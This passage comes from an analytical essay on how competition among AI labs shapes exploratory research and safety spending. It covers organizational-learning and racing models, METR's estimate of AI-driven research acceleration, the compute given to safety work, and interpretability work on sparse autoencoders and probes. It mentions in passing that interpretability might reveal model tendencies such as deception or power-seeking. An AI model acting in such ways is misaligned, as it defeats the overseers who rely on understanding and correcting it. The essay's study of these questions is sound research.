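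The Manhattan Project even continued research that could not help win the war. Oppenheimer knew from the beginning that a fusion bomb, which would use an ordinary atomic bomb to start a more powerful reaction, would not be ready in time. A small group still worked on the theory throughout the war because the potential was so great. The group was smaller than the one working on the backup design and had considerably fewer resources, so it took little away from the rest of the project.

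The project did abandon one slow line of research that turned out to be valuable. General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, dropped the centrifuge method of separating uranium. Small teams made centrifuges work after the war, and Ord says the machines became about 50 times more efficient than the other methods. The improvements were fairly minor and used existing engineering. He thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly and then only adjusted its details.

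### Which of these conditions AI labs share

AI labs share the Manhattan Project's sense of urgency and at least some of its uncertainty about methods. They differ from it more in budget, goals and who is in charge.

Lenfle says the project had almost unlimited resources, so adding a new method did not have to slow the others. The leading AI labs have plenty of money but limited compute. In Gan's model, a lab that split its compute evenly between two routes would need 17 months for work that would otherwise take 12. A lab that expects to win or lose by a few months could find a five-month delay too long to justify having a backup.

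An AI lab would benefit from an early trial like Nelson's prototype. It could build a small model in a new way, perhaps using very little of its compute. But a prototype is useful only if it predicts how the finished system will perform. If a new paradigm's advantages appear only at full scale, the lab has to pay for a full-scale model before it learns whether the idea is good.

The Manhattan Project's leaders also knew what they were trying to make. Physicists had already published the main facts about fission, and every method of enriching uranium produced the same material, so Groves could compare the methods and feed the output of one into another. AI labs have no such exact specification of the system that would give them a decisive advantage, so it is harder for them to judge whether a new paradigm is ahead of the established approach. They can still combine approaches, as OpenAI did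 when it trained language models to reason step by step.

Finally, Lenfle considers it essential that someone can oversee all the approaches and move resources among them. A research chief can do this within one lab, but nobody can do it across several. In the Hopenhayn and Squintani model, too, nobody owns an unsolved problem, so nobody can decide how many people should work on it. If all the labs choose language models, no coordinator can order one of them to try something else. If one does so anyway and fails, its rivals may never learn what it found unless its researchers publish or change jobs.

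## How exploration is judged inside a lab

A research chief can keep several approaches going within one lab, but each has to pass the lab's regular reviews. Managers compare results, move staff and compute toward whatever looks best, and decide whom to promote. These routine decisions can reduce exploration in a lab that is in a race, without anyone deciding that it should explore less.

### How firms lose good ideas

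March thought that even without rivals, organizations would drift toward what they already do well. He used a computer simulation to show how a firm can lose useful ideas just by training its staff thoroughly.

In the simulation, reality has 30 features, each of which is either 1 or −1. Fifty employees have beliefs about these features, some right, some wrong and some blank. The firm has a "code", meaning its accepted procedures and rules of thumb, which starts out blank. In each round, an employee whose belief differs from the code switches to the code's version with a fixed probability. The code moves toward the majority view among employees who are right about more features than the code is.

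March found that the firm ends up knowing more if its employees learn slowly from the code. When they learn fast, everyone soon agrees, and the code has too little time to absorb what the more unusual employees knew. If employees learn fast, the firm benefits from replacing some of them now and then. The newcomers know less on average than the people they replace, but they know different things.

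*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) makes the mechanism easier to see by reducing the simulation to one belief that is either right or wrong. Suppose the firm's procedure is wrong and only one employee knows it. Each month there is a 30 percent chance that the firm adopts the employee's view. If the employee has a 10 percent chance each month of giving in and following the procedure, the firm will end up with the right answer 81 percent of the time. If the chance of giving in is 90 percent, that falls to 32 percent. A lab in a hurry wants new staff to be productive with its current methods at once, which makes them more like the employee who is likely to give in.

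March's second model is about firms competing for first place. Learning a standard method usually improves a firm's average result and also makes its results more alike. Suppose each rival's result follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while a firm that has mastered the standard method has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. That firm beats a single rival 67 percent of the time. Against three rivals it comes first 36 percent of the time, still above an even share of 25 percent. Against nine, it comes first slightly less often than an even share of 10 percent, so the training hasn't improved its chance of winning. Because there are only a handful of leading AI labs, getting better at the standard method is still a sensible way for one to try to win.

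Daniel Levinthal and March took the argument further in *The Myopia of Learning* (1993). They wrote that learning makes organizations short-sighted, because people learn most from what is recent, nearby and successful. They called the resulting drift toward familiar methods the success trap.

They also described a failure trap, in which a firm explores too much. New ideas usually work badly at first, and a firm that drops each one for another after a poor start never gets good at any of them. So a lab that starts many unusual projects is not necessarily good at exploration, since it may cancel them too early to learn much.

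### A project that always fails its review

A reasonable-sounding rule can prevent all exploration. Suppose a team's known line of research yields 1 unit of progress a quarter. An untried line has a 20 percent chance of yielding 2 units a quarter and otherwise yields nothing, and one quarter of work is enough to find out which.

If the team stays with the known line for eight quarters, it makes 8 units of progress. If it explores first, it can expect 0.4 units in the first quarter. After that, it has a 20 percent chance of a line that yields 2 and an 80 percent chance of going back to the one that yields 1, for an average of 1.2 a quarter. The expected total over eight quarters is 8.8, so the team should explore.

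But a manager who cuts whatever trails the known line now would never allow the trial, because the untried line's expected yield in the first quarter is 0.4, compared with 1 for the known line. A moderately higher yield from success wouldn't change that decision. The untried line would have to yield at least 5 a quarter if it succeeded for its expected first quarter to match the known line's, although over eight quarters it is worth trying once it could yield 1.5.

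Reviewing the results doesn't correct the mistake either. Four out of five teams that explore will find nothing and finish with 7 units instead of 8. The benefit comes from the fifth team, which finishes with 16. A manager who compares individual teams at the end of the two years will therefore mostly see explorers who did worse, even though they made the right choice.

Exploring is worthwhile only if the team has more than four quarters in total. A lab that expects the race to end within a year should therefore stay with the known line, and its manager's rule would be correct. If the end date is uncertain, the team should explore as long as the race has less than a 25 percent chance of ending in any given quarter. That chance depends partly on rivals' arrival rates. A race can therefore give a lab a good reason to cut exploratory projects, but a manager following the quarterly rule would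 cut them even if the lab had ten years.

Frequent releases could make the problem worse. If a trial takes two quarters instead of one, exploring earns 8 over eight quarters, the same as the known line. A lab that reviews projects every month may also judge a quarter-long trial twice before the trial can produce results.

### Tolerating early failure

The manager's rule affects what researchers propose. Gustavo Manso modeled this in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, an employee works for two periods and can use a known method, try a new one or avoid work. The employer sees the results but not the choice, and must design pay that leads the employee to make the choice the employer wants.

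Manso found that pay plans that encourage exploration differ greatly from ordinary pay for performance. Under such a plan, the employer tolerates or even rewards early failure, and rewards later success. Someone who uses the known method is more likely to succeed early, so a bonus for early success encourages people to stick with that method. Manso also found that, to explore, employees need job security, prompt feedback and an employer that commits to its pay plan in advance.

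The earlier example gives the same result. Suppose a project leader earns a fixed share of the team's progress and chooses whichever line of research pays more on average. The figures below show the progress that counts toward the leader's pay.

| What the leader earns a share of | Known line | Exploring first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first quarter | 1 | 0.4 |
| All eight quarters, but the lab dismisses the leader if the trial fails | 8 | 3.2 |
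| All eight quarters, with no dismissal | 8 | 8.8 |
| The last four quarters, with no dismissal | 4 | 4.8 |

A leader who expects to lose the job after a failed trial will avoid the trial, even if their long-term pay includes a share of all eight quarters. The lab could offset that risk with severance, but the payment would have to be worth more than six quarters of the leader's normal pay.

A race makes it harder for a lab to keep a promise of time for exploratory work. A lab might promise a team two years, but if a rival releases a much better model after six months, the lab will want the team's compute back. A team that expects this will propose the same projects it would have proposed without the promise. Pay that depends on success years later is also worth less to people who think the race will be over by then.

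Florian Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. They all received notes from a previous manager describing a fairly profitable strategy in the business district. The best location was the school, but participants could discover this only by abandoning that strategy and accepting some bad rounds.

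Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to earn a fixed wage, half of the profits from every round, or half of the profits from only the last ten rounds. By the final round, about 80 percent of those who shared only the later profits were selling at the school, compared with about 60 percent of those on a fixed wage and 40 percent of those who shared the profits from every round.

In another part of the experiment, Ederer and Manso told some participants that the game would end early if their profits in the first half were too low. This made them explore less, though promising them a payment if the game ended early partly offset the effect. Ederer and Manso assigned the pay schemes at random, so differences in talent or boldness can't explain these results. But a bad round in the lemonade-stand game lasted only a few minutes and didn't affect anyone's career, so the results may not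 carry over fully to researchers in a lab.

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among real scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). At the time of the study, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded biomedical researchers in five-year terms. It chose people instead of specific projects, was lenient at the first renewal, and reduced funding gradually if it did not renew. Standard grants from the US National Institutes of Health were usually shorter and funded a project the scientist had described in advance, and the agency was much less forgiving of failure.

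Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, adjusting for their earlier records. They estimate that Hughes funding raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number in the most-cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Hughes investigators also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, as we would expect if they were taking more risks. Scientists who were simply better should have had fewer failures.

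The institute did not choose scientists at random, though, and may have seen promise that their records didn't show. It also gave them more money and prestige. The study therefore can't establish how much of the benefit came from patience. It does suggest that exploratory research needs years of protection, which is difficult for a company like Anthropic that earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old.

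### How many rivals is too many?

These studies are about how an employer or funder treats failure. In *Creativity Under Fire* (2020), Daniel Gross studied how rivals affect originality, using 122 online contests in which companies offered a prize for the best logo. Designers could enter several logos, and the company rated them from one to five stars while the contest was open. Gross used image-comparison software to measure how closely each new design resembled the designer's earlier ones.

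A designer with a top rating and no serious competition usually submitted small variations on the successful design. When another designer also had a top rating, the first was more likely to try something new. But designers who faced many strong rivals tended to stop submitting.

Designers might give up when they have many rivals because each can expect to win less. If the prize is $250 and a new design takes $20 worth of time, a designer with one equally good rival can expect to win $125. With twelve such rivals, the expected prize is about $19, so neither a variation nor a new idea is worth the effort.

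Gross's result fits the theory that a race makes risky work more attractive if the results come quickly. A new logo might fail, but it takes only hours to make and the company soon rates it. The study shows that competition can encourage people to leave a successful idea, but it doesn't show that they would do so if the alternative took a year. Hundreds of projects can also compete for the same compute inside a lab, as they do at OpenAI, and a researcher with an unusual idea may decide that it isn't worth proposing.

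### Learning from customers while competing for them

Some companies learn from the same people they are trying to attract. A search engine has to show users new kinds of results to find out whether they are better, but users who get poor results may switch to a competitor. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) models two companies in this position.

A bandit problem is a choice like that of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull earns money and gives information about that machine. A greedy gambler, who always plays the machine that looks best so far, often does badly in the long run because they may never discover a better one.

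In the model, each company has its own copy of the same set of machines. Users arrive one by one and choose a company, which pulls one of its machines to serve them. A company learns only from the users who choose it.

Aridor and colleagues proved that if every user picks the company with the better expected service, both companies should be greedy, meaning they should always use the method that currently looks best. Suppose two chatbot companies know a way of answering questions that satisfies 60 percent of users. They also have an untried way that would satisfy 50 percent on average but might turn out to satisfy 90 percent. If one company plans to test the new way on its next user, a well-informed user will go to the other company. Every later user will do the same, so the first company never runs its test and loses all its business.

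The result changes if a few users choose at random. If 10 percent do, the company that explores still gets about 5 percent of all users. If it then discovers that the new way satisfies 90 percent of users, it can win over everyone else. A sufficiently better method of exploring eventually attracts all the users who compare companies. But a rival can beat any such method by alternating it with greedy choices, so there may be no stable outcome.

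Aridor and colleagues also ran simulations in which users judge companies by their recent performance. When competition was intense, with users always choosing the company with the better reputation, greedy companies often won, though not in every case. A company that explored served some users worse and lost them, which left it with less to learn from and put it further behind. They call this a "death spiral".

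They also found that a company that entered the market first had a reason to explore more, while a latecomer was often better off being greedy. In the earlier models a laggard gambles, but its gamble takes no longer than safe research. A latecomer in this model has to offer worse service while it learns, and may lose its customers before it learns anything. A trailing lab may therefore be willing to bet on one bold product but not on a long period of trial and error with its customers.

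The model best fits the parts of AI development that depend on users, such as learning which answers they prefer. Labs have little room for such experiments when customers move quickly to the newest AI model, and more when customers are on long contracts. But a lab can test a new paradigm internally, without showing customers a worse product. Internal tests still need compute, and a lab that loses customers will have less money for it.

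### When AI makes ideas cheaper to try

If an AI model can write the code for an experiment in an hour, a researcher can try far more ideas, which might help exploration. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, provides some evidence of how much AI speeds up a lab's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

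METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

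Other explanations are possible. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's speed-up came about a year later and was about the same size. Anthropic could therefore have sped up by adopting the same change in training methods. In that case, much of the acceleration would have come from exploratory research that succeeded at another lab.

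Karthik Tadepalli accepts that AI has helped but thinks METR gives it too much of the credit. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a lab whose researchers become more productive should also give them more compute. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means R&D compute.

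In this model, if AI makes researchers three times as productive and their compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If the lab also triples their compute, progress triples. If each additional chip costs the same as the last, tripling compute is the best response, because only at that point does an extra chip add as much progress as it did before the productivity gain. This accounting attributes 55 percent of the speedup to AI and 45 percent to compute. Applied to METR's figure of 80 percent, it attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute.

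METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that claim does not cover compute for experiments. Tadepalli's split of the credit depends on Anthropic being able to get more compute without paying much more per chip. If it could not, AI deserves a larger share. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the dispute, quotes an Anthropic researcher who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

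Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, reaches a similar view of the bottleneck. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that AI would have to make researchers' work roughly four to nine times faster to double overall progress without extra compute. Most of that increase would go into overcoming the shortage of compute for experiments.

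Cheaper labor helps labor-intensive exploration much more than compute-intensive exploration. If an experiment needs $10,000 of labor and $2,000 of compute, and AI cuts the labor cost by 90%, the total falls from $12,000 to $3,000, and the lab can run four times as many for the same money. If an experiment needs the same labor but $200,000 of compute, the total falls only from $210,000 to $201,000. New paradigms that show their advantages only at large scale are compute-intensive, so AI assistance makes them only slightly cheaper to explore.

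Large tests of new paradigms may become harder to justify as AI helps staff prepare more experiments. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 small experiments a month but only enough staff to prepare 20. It can test a new paradigm with the compute of 80 small experiments without displacing any of them, because that compute would otherwise be idle. Once AI lets the same staff prepare 100 experiments, the test displaces 80. Most of those would probably be attempts to improve the established line of research, with results that arrive sooner and are easier to predict.

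It also matters which research AI speeds up. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to speed up a program that further trains an existing model. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Anyone can measure success on this task immediately by timing the program. METR's assessment of Anthropic also concerns well-specified tasks, so neither study establishes how much AI helps with research that takes years to judge.

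If AI helps mainly with work that is easy to measure, it will make the established line more productive but not the alternatives. In the quarterly review example, the team should stop exploring once AI raises the known line's yield from 1 to more than about 1.33 a quarter, if the untried line is no better than before. But if AI halves the length of the trial and the known line still yields 1, exploring earns 9.2 over eight quarters instead of 8.8. The overall effect depends on whether AI shortens trials of new ideas as much as it improves the old ones, and trials that consist mostly of training a large model will not get much shorter.

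Faster research could eventually favor exploration because, as Cotra notes, a lab that progresses faster also uses up the easy improvements faster. If the known line's yield falls by 10 percent after each quarter of work on it, and the untried line would keep yielding 2, exploring first yields about 7.4 over eight quarters, compared with 5.7 for staying with the known line. A manager who looked only at the first quarter would still reject exploring. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports that METR observed no strong diminishing returns, so Anthropic may have little reason to look elsewhere yet.

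As compute becomes the scarce input, how a lab divides it becomes the best measure of what the lab values. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs publish how they divide their compute, and gives a snapshot of its own figures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

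## Interpretability and safety research

Safety research has a further disadvantage when projects compete for compute, because even a successful safety study usually can't win the race for the lab that funds it, while a new paradigm might. Researchers have modeled the choice between speed and safety since 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*.

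In their model, several teams race to build a transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same setup. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, and a disaster destroys the prize for everyone. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory. At 1, that victory is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it is as good as winning. One minus enmity therefore corresponds to the runner-up share *s*.

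Suppose two teams can see each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.2 on a scale where complete safety would set a team back by 1. If *s* is 0, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it took more precautions, the other team could take fewer and overtake it, and would rather do that than lose. If *s* is 0.6, the other team has less reason to overtake, and the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. A stronger belief in decisive advantage therefore makes the outcome more dangerous, even with the same technology.

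Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about their own capability or their rivals'. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* doubted the part about a team's own capability, because a lab might greatly increase its safety spending if its leaders came to believe that their current work threatened human survival. In the model, however, a team that learns about its own capability learns only how likely it is to win.

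### More labs, less safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model each firm as dividing limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe, which they call doom, but delays the firm's arrival at AGI.

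The first main result is that when more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more of those resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does. This is likely because a firm's precautions matter only if it wins the race, and a firm with many rivals probably won't.

They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size. Above that size, the expected value of achieving AGI is negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm staying out of the race still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate".

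A simplified example shows how one extra lab can have this effect. Suppose that a lab that wins safely gets 100, and that a catastrophe costs every lab 300, including the losers. A careful lab's AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a fast lab's AI has a 30 percent chance. A fast lab is five times as likely to win as a careful one. The expected payoffs are:

| | Winner was careful | Winner was fast |
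| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning lab | 20 | −20 |
| Each losing lab | −60 | −90 |

With two careful labs, each expects a payoff of −20. A lab that switched to fast would win five times out of six but expect about −27, so both stay careful. With three careful labs, each expects −33.3, and a lab that switched would expect −31.4. One lab therefore switches, the others follow, and all three end up expecting −67. Even winning the race is then worth −20, but a lab that slowed down alone would expect −80, so all three keep racing.

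Two labs can also both stay fast even though both would do better by being careful. If both are fast, each expects −55, and one that slowed down without persuading the other would expect −72. But if one lab could publicly commit itself to being careful, the other's best reply would be to be careful too, and each would again expect −20. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues likewise find that a credible commitment to safety can slow a rival and leave both better off. In the three-lab version of the example, one lab's commitment doesn't change what the other two do.

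Limiting firms' resources doesn't always make AGI safer. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below a critical threshold, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that threshold, it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on compute could therefore reduce safety research in an industry of two or three labs.

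Economists disagree about the effect of adding rivals. In Polborn's (2025) model, the danger arises once there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. All players end up equally reckless, even if they value the prize differently, and the player most inclined to be reckless alone determines which levels of recklessness can last. If AI labs behave like this, one lab that strongly believes in decisive advantage could cause labs that don't share its belief to do less safety work.

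It is also unclear whether fear of catastrophe slows a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which every player faces the same risk, so the risk doesn't affect when each deploys its AI. Even a catastrophe twice as bad would not delay anyone. Similarly, volunteers in the 2026 race experiment were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. The risk does affect the decision in the example above, because a careful winner is less dangerous than a fast one. A lab has a selfish reason to fund safety research only if it thinks its own precautions would change the outcome.

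*Strategic Preemption* also describes work by Growiec and Prettner, who find that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk. A 10 percent annual chance of catastrophe reduces the value of future rewards about as much as adding 10 percentage points to the discount rate. Slow safety projects therefore lose value, even though the danger is the reason for doing them.

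### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three labs during takeoff, the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. In the model, if the labs race, takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If a common rule instead sets the same share for all three to maximize their combined payoff, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent.

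In this model, the race harms safety research by leaving it less time. Gan sets safety research at 5 percent of compute whether the labs race or not. Each month of research at that level reduces the remaining danger by about 8 percent. After 18 months, it has removed 79 percent of the danger that the most advanced AI would otherwise pose, and after 69 months it has removed 99.7 percent.

The model also connects the size of the runner-up's reward to a lab's budget. Every lab that survives keeps a basic stake, and the winner gets a prize on top of that. In Gan's baseline, a loser ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. Gan varies the prize while keeping the value of a head start constant:

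| What a loser keeps, relative to the winner | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 10% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A loser's share can therefore have a large effect even when it is well above 0. Gan doesn't let labs cut safety, so they take the extra compute for capability research from serving customers. Gan also omits income from customers during takeoff from the labs' payoffs, which makes it too easy for labs to take that compute.

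The labs go faster than the common rule would allow because they compete for the prize and because each counts only a third of the danger its speed creates, with the other two bearing the rest. Removing the competition alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If each lab first counts all of the danger it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent, and then removing the competition closes only 39 percent of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the competition closes 65 percent of the gap.

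If full-speed development has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent, the average share of the gap explained by the contest falls to 44 percent. The labs' neglect of the danger they impose on one another explains the rest.

These figures also depend on assumptions about the race. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then sets the value of a head start at whatever level would make them choose that. Gan therefore attributes to the race whatever speed the other forces can't explain. If takeoff at full speed took less than about 13 months, no value of a head start would lead labs to choose that split.

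Reaching 69 months would also require the labs to cut capability research to 0.06 percent of their compute, nearly a complete halt. If the rule could delay takeoff by no more than a year, it could achieve at most 30 months, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. If only one lab cut its capability research to 0.06 percent, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 percent to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57 percent. The direction of Gan's result is much more reliable than its size, and the same is true of the effect of one lab slowing down alone.

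### When labs would stop

A lab might agree to slow down if it knew its rivals would do the same. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can keep advancing their technology or stop permanently. Advancing raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends the industry. Once the risk is high enough compared with the extra profit, each firm prefers to stop if the other stops too.

In one example, if time is measured in years, disaster strikes at a rate of 0.2 a year at first, and the rate grows by about half every year.

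Advancing by itself raises a firm's profits at a rate of 0.3 a year, and taking market share from an equally advanced rival adds another 0.5 a year. Both firms would stop advancing after about one year if they weren't competing for market share, but with that competition they stop somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 years. By 3.5 years, the rate of disaster has reached 0.8 a year.

The firms stop in time only because each can see immediately that the other has stopped. If there is a delay, the first to stop falls behind until its rival notices, so both may continue until disaster. Both may also continue if each thinks the other is too likely never to stop. Faster information doesn't always help, because it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

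The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can't invest in safety, so the model doesn't predict safety budgets, but it suggests that a lab's willingness to give up speed depends on what it can observe about its rivals. Published compute figures could help labs observe each other. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process".

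### What labs spend on safety

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between July 13 and 20, 2026. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative. The estimate excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and the compute used to run safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous uses.

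The 6 percent is a share of research compute only. In the earlier allocation paper, Gan cites one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If Anthropic's research share is about that large, safety research uses a little over 4 percent of its total compute, close to the 5 percent in Gan's hypothetical lab.

One week is also a short time to measure. If safety normally takes 12 percent of research compute and a large training run doubles the compute used by all other research, safety's share falls to about 6 percent, even though its compute hasn't been cut. A series of such figures would be much more informative, particularly if it showed how safety's share changed after a rival released a better model.

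Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, which news reports interpret in different ways. 凤凰网 takes it to be safety's share of the research that AI carries out, which would mean that Anthropic's AI agents do proportionally more safety work than the company as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* takes it to be the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven research, in which case it does not measure safety work.

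Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute is a poor measure of total effort. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety project from April 2026 in which nine AI agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent of it in a week. A project like this takes up very little of a lab's compute budget. If safety research can make progress for about $22 per hour of agent work, a lab could usefully fund much more of it.

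OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. As Gan notes, the company pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Because this amount was fixed, its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company acquired more compute. If the total doubled every year, the share would fall from 20 percent in 2023 to 1.25 percent by 2027.

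Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after it was formed. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20 percent. The team never learned exactly how the company meant to calculate that figure.

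The episode shows how easily a lab can break a promise of compute when nobody outside can check it. It is weaker evidence that beliefs about decisive advantage affect funding, because Leike blamed a focus on products, and a company can favor products over safety just for this year's revenue.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on the long-term safety of AGI at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described people giving up one by one, so the decline doesn't show that OpenAI cut their budget. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, by contrast, said that month that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent so far in 2024. A safety team can therefore grow during a race, though it may still shrink as a share of the company.

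Comparing labs' current spending would require them all to measure it the same way. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic considers its own measurements a prototype, and that comparisons between labs still lack a common method and independent checks.

### Interpretability against the clock

In his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argued that expecting fast progress is a reason to spend more on interpretability. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and considered it unacceptable for people to know so little about how such systems worked. He hoped for something like a medical scan of a model, which would reveal tendencies such as deception or power-seeking. He expected this to take five to ten years at the pace of research at the time.

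If interpretability needs at least five years and powerful AI arrives in two, the research will finish too late. A lab that shared Amodei's expectations and cared only about winning would drop it, but one that also wanted to survive building powerful AI would have a reason to speed it up. Amodei chose to speed it up and set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. He also urged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to put more resources into the field.

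A short deadline also affects which interpretability research a lab chooses, since a tool that catches one kind of misbehavior may be ready long before anyone understands a whole model. Google DeepMind moved toward such tools in 2025 and gave technical reasons for doing so.

Much of the field had been working on sparse autoencoders. A language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope each feature will represent something recognizable, such as a city or a false statement. If the method worked well, they could use the active features to tell which ideas a model was representing.

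In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of prompt not seen in training. They compared detectors built on the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a much simpler method that learns a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar types of prompt. The autoencoder-based detectors did well on familiar types but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones.

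Part of the problem was that the autoencoder lost information. A linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the model's activity also did worse than one trained on the original activity. The team decided to lower the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though it still considered them useful for some purposes, such as finding unexpected patterns in data.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues on the same team described a broader change. They had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Instead, they would choose problems that mattered directly for making advanced AI safe, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on tasks with clear results.

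We would expect this change in a race, but a sensible team would also respond this way to a disappointing method. The negative results came from a fair test against an alternative that needed fewer resources, and they would have been a good reason to change course even at a lab with no rivals. Researchers moved from one kind of interpretability to another, so the change doesn't show that Google DeepMind wanted less interpretability research. A race might still have influenced how long the team was willing to wait for the older approach to improve.

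At the end of 2026, Amodei's deadline is close. Gan notes that Amodei's recent proposals call for labs to spend the time gained from slower development on safety research, which suggests he doesn't think they have enough time at their present speed. Anthropic's funding announcement in May still listed interpretability as one use of the money. Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach depends less on the deadline, because a probe that detects one kind of misuse is useful even if nobody fully understands the model.

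### Safety research that pays

Interpretability research can help a lab in a race, because a lab that could explain its model's decisions could sell to customers that its rivals can't serve. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a commercial advantage, especially in industries that value explanations, such as mortgage lending, where lenders must by law be able to explain their decisions. He told competitors to invest in interpretability themselves if they didn't want Anthropic to gain that advantage.

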